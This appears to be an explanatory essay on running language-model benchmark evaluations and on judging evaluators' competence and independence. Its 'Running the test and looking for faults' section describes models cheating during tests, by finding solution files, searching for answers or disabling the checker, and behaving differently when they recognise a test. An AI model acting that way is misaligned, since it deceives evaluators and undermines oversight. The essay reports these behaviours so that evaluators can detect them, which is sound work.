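Suppose a farmers' cooperative hires a small evaluation firm to test how well a language model can identify crop diseases from written descriptions, and the firm finds a benchmark with 200 questions.

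### What the guidance leaves out

The cooperative might also have questions that it can't answer with this kind of test. The table lists five types of test that the Network excludes, with a question that the cooperative could use each one to answer.

| Excluded test | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Safeguard test | Can someone get the model to explain how to spread a crop disease on purpose? |
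| Agent test | Can the model order the right treatment through a supplier's website? |
| Expert assessment | Do plant pathologists think its diagnoses match a professional's? |
| Propensity test | How often does it recommend a pesticide that the farmer doesn't need? |
| Human uplift study | Do farmers identify diseases better with the model than with a search engine? |

These exclusions cover much of what worries governments about advanced AI, such as agents that act without instruction and models that help novices do harm. An evaluator could follow every step and still learn only how a model performs on a set of questions. The Network thinks many of its practices still apply to agents, but refers evaluators to more detailed guidance from NIST and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents.

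The Network also does not cover how to interpret results. If the model identifies 60% of the diseases, the cooperative has to decide for itself whether that is good enough.

### The status of NIST AI 800-2

For much of the detail, the Network sends readers to NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. This is still a draft, as far as NIST's public pages show. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026, and the Network still cited it as an "Initial Public Draft" in July. The international guidance therefore relies on an American document that NIST may yet change. (NIST AI 200-2, released in August 2026, is a separate draft with a confusingly similar number.)

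NIST's draft usefully goes beyond the Network's guidance by addressing developers and deployers as well as outside evaluators, and by including a full section on analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks whose answers a program can verify and don't change over time, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people. For example, a benchmark would be better for testing whether a model can name a disease than for testing how well it comforts a farmer who has lost a harvest.

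### Setting the objective and defining what to measure

The evaluator begins with the reason for the test. To choose between two models, the cooperative needs to know how much their performance differs. If it wants to replace a telephone advice line, it needs to know how the model compares with the people who answer the phone.

Next, the firm defines the measurement construct, the specific ability it wants to measure. "Knowledge of farming" is too vague. "Identifying common diseases of wheat and potatoes from a farmer's written description" is much better, because it shows that the test excludes photographs, livestock and treatment advice. The Network also asks evaluators to look for separate skills within the construct. A model might know every symptom but not the local names farmers use, and a single score would combine the two kinds of knowledge.

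The firm then has to consider construct validity, the degree to which the test measures this ability. Suppose the benchmark's questions come from university exams and describe "chlorotic lesions with necrotic centres", where a farmer would write "yellow spots going brown in the middle". The benchmark may then measure knowledge of textbooks more than the ability to help farmers. Even with well-written questions, the firm would need external validity, meaning that the test's results hold in real use. The Network notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, which matters to developers that have signed the code.

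The objective also affects which score to use. The cooperative may care most about recall, the share of diseased crops that the model detects, because one missed case of potato blight can ruin a harvest. If treatment is expensive, the cooperative may care more about precision, the share of the model's warnings that are correct.

### Choosing a benchmark

Evaluation platforms such as Inspect and Moonshot include many public benchmarks. For each benchmark under consideration, the Network asks the evaluator to record what it is meant to measure, how strong the evidence is that it does so, and whether it measures the ability directly. Where possible, someone should read the questions.

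The benchmark also has to be suitably difficult. If all the leading models score 97%, it is saturated and can't show which is best. A human score makes any result easier to understand. A model's score of 60% might seem less poor to the cooperative if its own advisers score 55% on the same questions.

According to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), the NIST draft recommends putting canary strings (unique sequences of characters) in test material so that evaluators can check whether a model was trained on it.

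Keeping the questions secret offers better protection against memorised answers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST service, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. It started with models that process images as well as text, using tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Anyone with an original dataset can apply to have NIST test leading models on it. Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive says the company withheld the data so that models could not learn the test.

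When a benchmark's questions are secret, an outside evaluator can't read them to judge construct validity and has to rely on the benchmark's owner. The owner could reduce this problem by publishing a few sample questions and letting independent experts read the rest in confidence.

### Writing the protocol

The protocol sets out which questions and settings the firm will use, how it will put the questions to the model and how it will mark the answers. The Network recommends three principles from the NIST draft: comparability, external validity and cost control.

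To compare models, the firm must always mark every model's answers the same way. Whether it should also give every model the same prompt depends on the objective. If the cooperative has already written the instructions for its application, the firm should give those to each model. If the cooperative wants to know what each model could do, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another would make the comparison unfair.

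More computing power can also raise a score. DCOD cites an example from the draft in which an agent has a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Without a common limit, one agent could beat another only because it worked longer.

The evaluator should also consider whether a program should mark the answers. A program can easily check the name of a disease, but not whether a worried farmer would understand the explanation. The Network warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to favour tests that a program can score. The firm could let a program mark the diagnoses and ask farmers to judge a sample of the explanations.

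### Capability elicitation and the three-way split

A model may do badly on a test because the firm used poor prompts, settings or tools. Capability elicitation corrects for this by adjusting them, but how far to go depends on the test's objective. A test for misuse usually aims to measure the best performance a determined criminal could get, while the cooperative's test aims to measure the performance a well-built application would give farmers.

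The firm may fit its prompt to the particular questions in the test. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the highest score. Even if every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%, some will score higher by luck. If their scores varied independently, the best would average about 73%. Because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but the reported score would still overstate the model's accuracy.

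The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap, and considers failure to keep them apart one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. The firm could divide its 200 questions like this:

- 4 for exploration, to see how the model responds and whether the instructions make sense (the Network suggests 2 to 5)
- 146 for tuning, to compare prompts and settings (73%, within the suggested 70–80%)
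- 50 for the reported result, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over (25%, within the suggested 20–30%)

The evaluator should record each change it made, including those it abandoned, along with the reason and the effect. Readers can then judge whether one model received more help than another.

### Tuning against precision

This split protects the result from exaggeration but makes it imprecise. If the model's true accuracy is *p* and the firm asks *n* questions, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

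standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 6.9 percentage points for 50 questions and 3.5 points for all 200. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side. If the model gets 30 of the 50 questions right, the firm can report a score of 60%, with an interval from about 46% to 74%. This result can't establish whether the model is worse than a coin toss at telling healthy plants from sick ones or right nearly three times out of four.

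Comparing two models is even harder, because both scores are uncertain. With 50 separate questions for each model, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 10 points. Using the same questions for both usually helps, because neither model can get an easier set by chance.

The firm can measure the result more precisely by tuning on fewer questions. If it uses 4 questions for exploration, 46 for tuning and 150 for the result, the standard error falls to 4.0 points. But luck then has more influence on which prompt it chooses, because it is comparing them on only 46 questions. That may be acceptable for comparing three very different prompts, but it works poorly for 40 similar ones.

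The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and points out that the number of questions in the exploration and tuning sets matters more than their share. With 2,000 questions, the firm could tune on 200 and have almost 1,800 left for the result, which would lower the standard error to about 1.2 points. For a benchmark of only 200, the suggested split puts too many questions in the tuning set unless elicitation is difficult. If the cooperative has already fixed the prompt and settings, the firm doesn't need a tuning set.

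Before they start, evaluators can use power analysis to estimate how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true accuracies of 60% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 350 separate questions per model. If the cooperative cares about a difference that small, the firm should tell it before accepting payment that 200 questions are too few.

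### Why asking the same questions again is not enough

The firm could ask each of its 50 questions ten times and collect 500 answers. The ten answers to one question are not independent evidence about other questions, so it would be wrong to put 500 into the formula and claim a standard error of 2.2 points.

Suppose half of all crop-disease questions are easy and half are hard. The model always gets the easy ones right and has a 20% chance with each hard one, so its overall accuracy is 60%. By chance, the firm's 50 questions might include 30 easy ones, and asking the same questions again won't change that proportion.

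The uncertainty has two parts. One is the difference between questions, which here has a variance of 0.16. The other is the model's inconsistency on the same question, with an average variance of 0.08. If the firm asks each of *n* questions *k* times, then:

standard error = √((0.16 + 0.08 / *k*) / *n*)

With 50 questions asked once each, the uncertainty in the score is 6.9 points, as before. Asking each question ten times reduces it only to 5.8 points, and asking each a million times would not bring it below 5.7. Asking 500 different questions once each would reduce it to 2.2 points.

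Repetition is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalised accuracy, which is how well the model would do on all questions of a similar kind. If the firm's set contains 25 questions of each kind, ten attempts at each question bring the standard error for benchmark accuracy down to 1.3 points, while the standard error for generalised accuracy stays at 5.8. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark therefore may not be good evidence that they differ on similar questions outside it.

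The cooperative cares about generalised accuracy, because farmers will ask questions beyond the 50 in the benchmark. This measure still covers only questions similar to those 50. If they all came from university exams, adding more exam questions would give a more precise estimate of the model's exam performance, but would not make the benchmark more like the messages farmers send.

### What a mixed model adds

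The report by Keller and colleagues is NIST AI 800-3, which NIST published in February 2026 without labelling it a draft. It recommends that evaluators state their statistical assumptions, and it demonstrates a method called a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(chance of a right answer / chance of a wrong one) = ability − difficulty

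"Mixed" means that the method treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a wider population of questions, but estimates a fixed ability for each AI model. For example, a model with an ability of about 0.4 has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty and about a 36% chance on a question one unit harder.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the method's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler averages but had narrower confidence intervals.

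It also revealed differences that an average would hide. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of penguins and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a question on the penguin task than on the logic task, but their performance also varied more from one penguin question to another. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty ratings that question writers assigned had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. People and models may struggle with different things, or the writers' ratings may be wrong.

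The extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data, though NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them. The cooperative's firm has only one or two models and 50 questions, so it would learn much less about each question's difficulty than Keller and colleagues did from 22 models. It would probably do better to report a plain average with the right standard error. A mixed model makes more sense when an evaluator has many AI models or repeated answers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, uses one to account for repeated answers to the same prompt across different test conditions.

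### Should every evaluation measure reliability?

Repeated attempts also show whether a model is consistent, which matters a great deal if nobody checks its work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should make reliability an evaluation objective alongside capability. It divides reliability into four parts: consistency between attempts, robustness to changes such as different wording, the system's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures.

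For example, one model might fail on potato diseases every time, so the cooperative could send potato farmers to a human adviser. Another model with the same average score might fail unpredictably on every crop, which would leave the cooperative with no simple remedy. A missed blight is also far worse than a misspelled name, but both lower an accuracy score by the same amount.

The researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more than 500 times in total. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while the researchers' overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. They described these findings as preliminary and based on a small number of benchmarks, and the comparison does not include models released in 2026. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a more accurate model is more reliable, though the gap between accuracy and reliability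 may have changed since.

Princeton University's researchers wanted the protocol to make repeated runs a fundamental requirement, and used five per task themselves. The NIST draft lets evaluators choose the number of attempts by weighing cost against uncertainty. For question-and-answer tests, NIST's approach seems right. If the firm could collect only 250 answers, it could ask 250 different questions once, with a standard error of 3.1 points in the example above, or 50 questions five times, with a standard error of 5.9. Requiring five runs would nearly double the uncertainty about generalised accuracy.

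The researchers have the stronger case for agents that act without supervision. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt has only a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row. NIST could recommend repeated runs by default for such agents. For other tests, it could suggest repeating a small subset of questions to check consistency.

An evaluator should also explain how it combines repeated attempts. In the crop example, the model averages 60% over five attempts. If the firm counts a question as correct when *any* of the five attempts is right, a measure called pass@5, the expected score is about 84%. If it requires most of the five to be right, the score is about 53%. The cooperative can learn very little from one of these numbers if the report doesn't name the method. Pass@5 would be particularly misleading here, because a farmer with five diagnoses doesn't know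 which one to believe.

### Discrimination and other social harms

An average can also hide worse results for some groups. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, asked NIST to pay more attention to this problem. The alliance had applied the draft guidance to models that recommend houses to buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means suggesting different neighbourhoods to buyers of different races.

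It concluded that the most important decisions come at the beginning, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. This is convincing, because a benchmark that asks only for facts about mortgages won't reveal steering, however many questions it includes or how careful the statistics are. The alliance asked for tests of disparate treatment, in which people who differ only in a characteristic such as race get different answers, and of disparate impact, in which a system's results disadvantage a group. NIST could recommend both kinds of test for housing, lending, employment and similar uses without changing the rest of the draft.

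Tests that compare groups need a larger sample. Suppose the cooperative's members write in five languages and the firm has ten questions in each. At 60% accuracy, the standard error for each language is about 15 points, so the test could easily miss serious unfairness or suggest unfairness that doesn't exist. An evaluator who plans to report results by group needs enough questions for the smallest group, not just enough in total.

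The alliance also wanted NIST to require monitoring after launch and make some tests mandatory. Those requests fit the draft less well, because the guidance is voluntary and a benchmark can't monitor a system in use. The alliance's request for human review has better support from the housing test, where people who checked the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that automatic scoring had missed.

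NFHA also pointed out that a company may withdraw the model that marks the answers, which is a problem for anyone who repeats a test over time. An evaluator can prepare for this by keeping a set of human-marked answers and checking any replacement model against it.

### Running the test and looking for faults

The evaluator should first run a few questions to check that the software works and saves the results, then run larger trials before the full test. The Network recommends looking for faults throughout, partly by reading transcripts, which record the model's inputs and outputs. Four problems deserve particular attention because each can produce a believable but wrong score.

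**Automated graders.** Suppose a language model marks the diagnoses. It accepts 95% of the correct ones but also 15% of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is 60%, the reported score will be 63% (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15), and asking more questions will not remove the error. The firm can detect it by having people mark a representative sample. It can then correct the score:

true accuracy = (reported score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

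Here, (0.63 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) gives 60% again. The two shares are also estimated from a sample, so the correction adds some uncertainty. The Network suggests comparing several graders or marking schemes, and mentions prediction-powered inference, a more general way to combine many machine marks with a few human ones. The firm should report how often the grader agreed with the human markers.

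**Exploiting flaws.** A model may find the right answer without doing the task. It might look up the benchmark online, find a file with the solutions or disable the part of a program that checks its work. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* notes that CAISI has published lessons from its own experience with agents that cheat. According to Smith, CAISI considers the decision to allow internet access especially consequential, because access lets a model search for answers. The evaluator should switch it off unless the task needs it, isolate the test environment and search the transcripts for shortcuts. Its report should give the number of suspicious attempts and explain whether it counted them as failures, excluded them or ran them again. If it deletes them without reporting this, readers can't tell how much the decision affected the score.

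**Recognising a test.** A model may behave differently when the prompt looks like a test, for example because the questions are neatly numbered or the company is obviously fictional. If the model mentions this in its written reasoning, the firm should report how often and discuss how it might affect the result. If the model doesn't mention it, that is only weak evidence that its behaviour was unaffected, because a model may respond to the signs of a test without saying so. The Network considers how to measure this an open research question. The problem probably matters less when testing whether a model can name crop diseases than when testing whether it will follow rules. More realistic questions would help in both cases.

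**The firm may unknowingly be testing a degraded copy of the model.** A hosting company might have compressed the weights to save money (quantisation), shortened the amount of text the model can read, or introduced a software error. The Network recommends using the exploration set to check that results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores. The firm's exploration set has only four questions, so this check can catch only a very obvious fault. An intact model with 80% accuracy would get at least three of the four right about 82% of the time, but a degraded copy with 60% accuracy would still do so about 48% of the time. The 146 tuning questions would be a much better check, provided the developer has published a score for the same benchmark and the firm uses the same prompts. The report should name the model version, the hosting company and any unexplained difference.

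These checks take time, and the Network does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should do first. Reading the questions and a sample of transcripts would be a sensible start, because it takes little computing and can reveal a bad benchmark, a faulty grader or a model that is cheating.

### What to record and report

The Network considers it best practice to preregister an evaluation. Before starting work with the model, the evaluator documents the planned experiments, and even drafts the report, then has both reviewed and approved. This makes it harder to switch measures after seeing which one gives the most attractive result.

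During the test, the firm should keep the full logs from the model and the grader. It should also record the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts, the model's settings and whether its safeguards were on. One setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers, because other parts of the system also vary. The firm should label each log as coming from a trial, from tuning or from the final test, so that nobody mixes them up later.

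The NIST draft asks evaluators to make qualified claims, which go no further than the evidence. Suppose a model correctly answers 30 of 50 exam-style questions about wheat and potato diseases. Reporting that "the model is 60% accurate at diagnosing crop diseases" would claim too much. An evaluator could instead report the score with its 95% confidence interval of 46% to 74%, name the model version, and describe the questions. The report would also state that the prompt was tuned on separate questions, that the model had one attempt at each question, and that the test did not cover real farmers' messages, photographs or treatment advice.

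Transcripts would let others check the marking and look for problems that the firm missed. Princeton University researchers used transcripts from a customer-service benchmark to find that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy scores had not revealed. They wanted NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a condition of any meaningful safety evaluation of agents. But publishing every transcript would reveal the questions, and future models could then learn the answers. The firm could publish the transcripts from its tuning questions and let a few reviewers see those from the final 50 questions in confidence.

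## What qualifies an evaluator as competent and independent?

Few buyers can repeat an evaluation themselves, so they have to judge whether to trust the evaluator. AI safety institutes offer little help with this. NAAIMES calls third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of AI, but its advice covers how to run a test, and any firm can claim to have followed it. Requirements for the evaluators themselves come mostly from the European Commission, the state of California, standards bodies and evaluators' own associations.

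### Four things to check

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone sabotage a water treatment plant, and a 12-person firm offers to test it.

The evaluating firm needs people who know the subject. Someone who has run a water plant can tell a workable plan from a confident but useless one, and may notice a brief remark that would save an attacker weeks of work. A buyer can check these people's degrees, publications and employment records, but a professional body for water engineers could judge their experience much better.

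This kind of competence doesn't transfer well between subjects. In guidelines summarised by Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology and colleagues warn that evaluations may need experts in fields as different as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. A certificate of competence in "AI evaluation" would therefore mean little unless it named the subject. Experts in some subjects are scarce. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) noted in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, a developer may have to work with government agencies or pay more to attract suitable people.

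Testing a model is a separate skill from knowing the subject. The water engineer might ask the model 20 questions whose answers are all in a public manual, or take a refusal as proof that the model can't help. An experienced tester would avoid both mistakes but might not recognise a dangerous answer. CVs are weak evidence of testing skill. A better test would be to give the firm a model with planted faults and count how many the firm finds. A national institute could run such a trial, since it already has staff who test models.

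According to Ee and colleagues, an evaluator's independence depends mainly on who selects and pays it, who sets the scope and methods, who controls access to the model, and who decides what to report and to whom. Checking this requires reading the contract, the firm's accounts and the employment histories of its staff, which a buyer can rarely do. That is a good reason for a separate authority, such as an audit oversight board, to set and monitor the rules on conflicts of interest, as Ee and colleagues suggested.

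Quality control keeps a firm's routine work as good as the sample it shows clients. For example, a second person re-marks some of the answers, and somebody keeps the logs and corrects published mistakes. An outsider can verify this only by inspecting ordinary jobs. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European body that would vet and approve evaluators, review their fitness periodically, and audit their methods and results. The paper modelled the policing of evaluators' conduct on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

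Readers can do some of this checking too if the evaluator publishes enough. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* helps by encouraging evaluators to state what risk they are testing for and what kind of user the test represents. The meaning of a report that the model gave "no significant help" with the water plant depends on whether the test imitated a curious teenager or a trained saboteur.

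### What the existing requirements cover

The most detailed public requirements for outside evaluators of advanced models are in Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is final but voluntary, and this chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They have to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk in each evaluation team. The appendix gives three indicative qualifications:

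- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Any one of these can count, so a water engineer with three years' experience would qualify as a team member without having tested a model. An outside firm as a whole must meet a stricter test. The firm must have significant expertise in the risk and be skilled and experienced in evaluating models. It must also protect its information systems and, if it needs to see commercial secrets, agree to keep them.

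The developer decides whether a firm meets this description. It may also go ahead without an outside evaluator if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A developer that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Interface, a European think tank, had asked for third-party assessment by default, with a similar exemption after a four-week search. But it also wanted the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators, and Appendix 3 contains none. Without one, a developer that would rather avoid an outside test can set strict requirements for applicants and report that nobody met them.

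California's governor signed two laws on the subject in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. They must address expertise, methods, independence and conflicts of interest, but the agency decides how much expertise is "sufficient". Developers do not have to hire these organisations.

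AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, which must open by 1 January 2029. From then on, an unregistered firm may not sell or conduct a "covered" audit. The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that tests a model's knowledge of water plants only because the developer wants to know the result would probably not have to register. Registration also doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse the firms on the list.

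The other instruments are private. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

| Instrument and status | Competence | Independence | Quality control | Who checks |
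|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 (final, voluntary) | Expertise in the risk; skill and experience in testing models | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | Tests must be valid and reproducible | The developer that appoints the evaluator |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Not its main concern | Minimum conditions for independence and access | Transparency about the evaluation | Evaluators apply it to themselves |
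| SB 813 (law; criteria due by 2028) | "Sufficient technical expertise"; suitable metrics and methods | Market-rate pay that does not depend on the result; no operational or management dependence | Annual report; the state can withdraw the designation | Government Operations Agency |
| AB 1405 (law; registry due by 2029) | A team with the knowledge and skills for that audit | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | Reports state their limits; auditors keep records for 10 years | The same agency, mainly after complaints |
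| ISO/IEC 17025 (current edition 2017, voluntary) | Trained staff, validated methods and estimates of uncertainty | Impartiality, with risks to it identified and managed | Internal audits and comparison with other laboratories | A national accreditation body |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (published 2025, voluntary) | Audit teams that understand AI as well as management systems | Impartiality rules for certification bodies in general | Internal reviews of audits and decisions | A national accreditation body |

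None of the six comes from an AI safety institute in the usual sense. The EU Code comes closest, since the Commission houses the AI Office and appointed the independent experts who led the drafting. But the Code's qualifications did not come from an institute's experience of hiring or supervising evaluators.

The two ISO standards cover different kinds of work, and neither was written with advanced language models in mind. An accreditation body could use ISO 17025 to examine how the 12-person firm runs its tests. ISO 42006 would be irrelevant to that work because it covers auditors who examine how an organisation manages AI. Accreditation under ISO 42006 therefore does not show that a firm can measure a model's knowledge.

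The wording on money also differs. The European Commission text defines an independent evaluator as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. California's SB 813 uses nearly the same phrase but omits "financial", and it expressly allows an organisation to take payment from the company it assesses. The Code doesn't explain when ordinary fees become dependence. Taken literally, it might exclude any firm that could not survive losing one large client, including many small specialists. SB 813 is easier to satisfy, but evaluators can still be paid by the companies they assess, which is the main source of pressure on them.

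### When the developer chooses and pays

A developer that selects and pays its evaluator can influence the result without asking anyone to lie, because the evaluator wants another contract and needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were leaving unsaid as a result. Her account is second-hand and doesn't show how often evaluators soften their reports.

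A developer that chooses which evaluator's report to publish can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest and competent. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent firm has a 70% chance of finding. A developer that hires one firm at random and publishes its report has a 30% chance of publishing one that misses the flaw. If it hires four firms and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), assuming that the firms' successes are independent.

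Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, compared this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. The incentive is similar, but a bond eventually pays or defaults, which exposes a bad rating. A dangerous capability may go unused for years, so a lenient AI evaluator could keep a good reputation for longer than a lenient rating agency.

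Developers have honest reasons to pay for outside tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's own expertise. A company that wants to find flaws before criminals do will prefer a strict evaluator, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from a company that wants reassurance.

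Developers also have more reason to want a favourable report when it benefits them more. An early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had approved private bodies certify models. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, the court would have started by presuming that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law drops this presumption, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

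### Would disclosure help?

The easiest remedy is to require the evaluator and the developer to disclose their relationship. Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators. They wanted evaluators to meaningfully disclose conflicts of interest, act to reduce them and keep full editorial control.

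Which facts the parties disclose matters a great deal. If the firm testing the water-plant risk states that the developer paid for the work, it probably tells readers only what they had guessed. It would help more to know that the developer provides 60% of the firm's income, since losing that developer would hurt the firm more than losing one of 30 clients would. It would help most to know that the developer hired three other firms for the same job. In the example above, two or three of the four would probably have found the flaw, and a reader who knew about the other firms could ask for their reports.

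California's disclosure requirements are incomplete. An organisation designated under SB 813 must report each year any changes to its funding that bear on its independence. AB 1405 requires auditors to publish the standards they use, any accreditations and a description of their services, but not their clients or the share of income each provides. Disclosure also doesn't remove a firm's temptation to favour a client it depends on, and readers with no alternative report can only guess how much to discount the findings.

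The letter also made the stronger suggestion that developers should give several groups access to the same model. If the four firms in the example all published their findings, the chance that all of them missed the flaw would be less than 1% (0.3⁴). The same four tests that gave the developer a 76% chance of a clean report would then almost always reveal the flaw. The benefit would be smaller in practice because firms that use similar methods tend to miss the same things. It also depends on whether the access agreement allows the firms to publish.

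### Limits on an evaluator's other business

Rules can forbid the relationships most likely to bias a report. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not assess a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the client. It also may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months in a position with real involvement in the subject of the audit. The bill also bars people conducting an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the client. Under SB 813, payment to a verification organisation may not depend on its findings.

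These rules are sensible, and a regulator can check them against contracts and employment records. The restriction on employment is the weakest. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. In the final version, the restriction ends when the person stops working on the audit, so an auditor could write a favorable report and apply for a job with the developer a few days later.

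The rules also don't address the most common pressure, the hope of being hired again to do the same work. According to research on auditing in other industries that Ee and colleagues cited, the sale of other services and the length of an auditor's tenure both influence independence. Requiring developers to change evaluators every few years would limit tenure, and an evaluator in its last year would have little to gain by pleasing the developer.

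Rotation means that a new team has to learn how the developer's systems work. Strict limits on past employment can exclude the people who know most, because many of those who understand advanced models have worked for the few companies that build them. Limiting each person's role in a particular audit, as AB 1405 does, keeps more of these people available than banning every firm that employs someone who used to work for a developer.

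### Pooled and public funding

Pooled funding makes an evaluator's income less dependent on any one developer. Companies, governments or both pay into a fund, which pays for the tests. Siegel-Singh favours this, and Anthropic has endorsed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio. One version, proposed in Tech Policy Press, is an "AI Assessment Fund" that frontier companies would finance jointly. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. According to the proposal, charitable funding, which has filled the gap so far, is unpredictable and too small to support the field.

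Its choice of founder is awkward because the Forum's members are the companies whose models the fund would pay people to test. If they also appoint the people who spend the money, an evaluator that annoys one member may worry about its reputation with all of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, and the second matters more for independence. A fund with industry money and an independent board could work if contributors can't withdraw their money because they dislike a result.

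Ee and colleagues suggested that governments provide evaluators with money or computing power, because developers would otherwise have to supply the resources evaluators need and so gain influence over them. But publicly funded evaluators would depend on the government instead. A ministry that wants to attract AI companies might not welcome a harsh report, and its budget can change when a new government takes office.

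Even a neutral fund doesn't stop a developer from picking which of the funded firms will test its model. If the developer can pick, evaluators will still have to please it, and it can choose the one known to be most lenient.

### Assignment by a neutral body

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel-Singh, proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, oversee them and finance their work through industry fees. The clearinghouse, which has no existing equivalent, would also match each audit with an auditor as a neutral intermediary.

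In the example of the hidden flaw, assignment lowers the chance of a clean report from 76% back to 30%, because the developer gets one evaluator and can't discard its findings for another's. A firm that wants more work also has to satisfy the clearinghouse, which has no product to sell, rather than the developer.

The clearinghouse has three difficulties. The fees are "opt-in", so a developer that expects a bad result could stay out, unless customers or a law gave it a strong reason to take part. The pool of evaluators may also be too small. If only two accredited firms understand water plants, and one has just worked for the developer, the clearinghouse can only choose the other. Finally, the clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, and the Federation itself says that court decisions and partisan influence are eroding the independence of federal agencies. Garcia and Siegel-Singh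 see private auditors under public supervision as a way round this. That would partly protect the auditors' daily work, but a government that controlled the clearinghouse could still influence who became accredited and who got the assignments.

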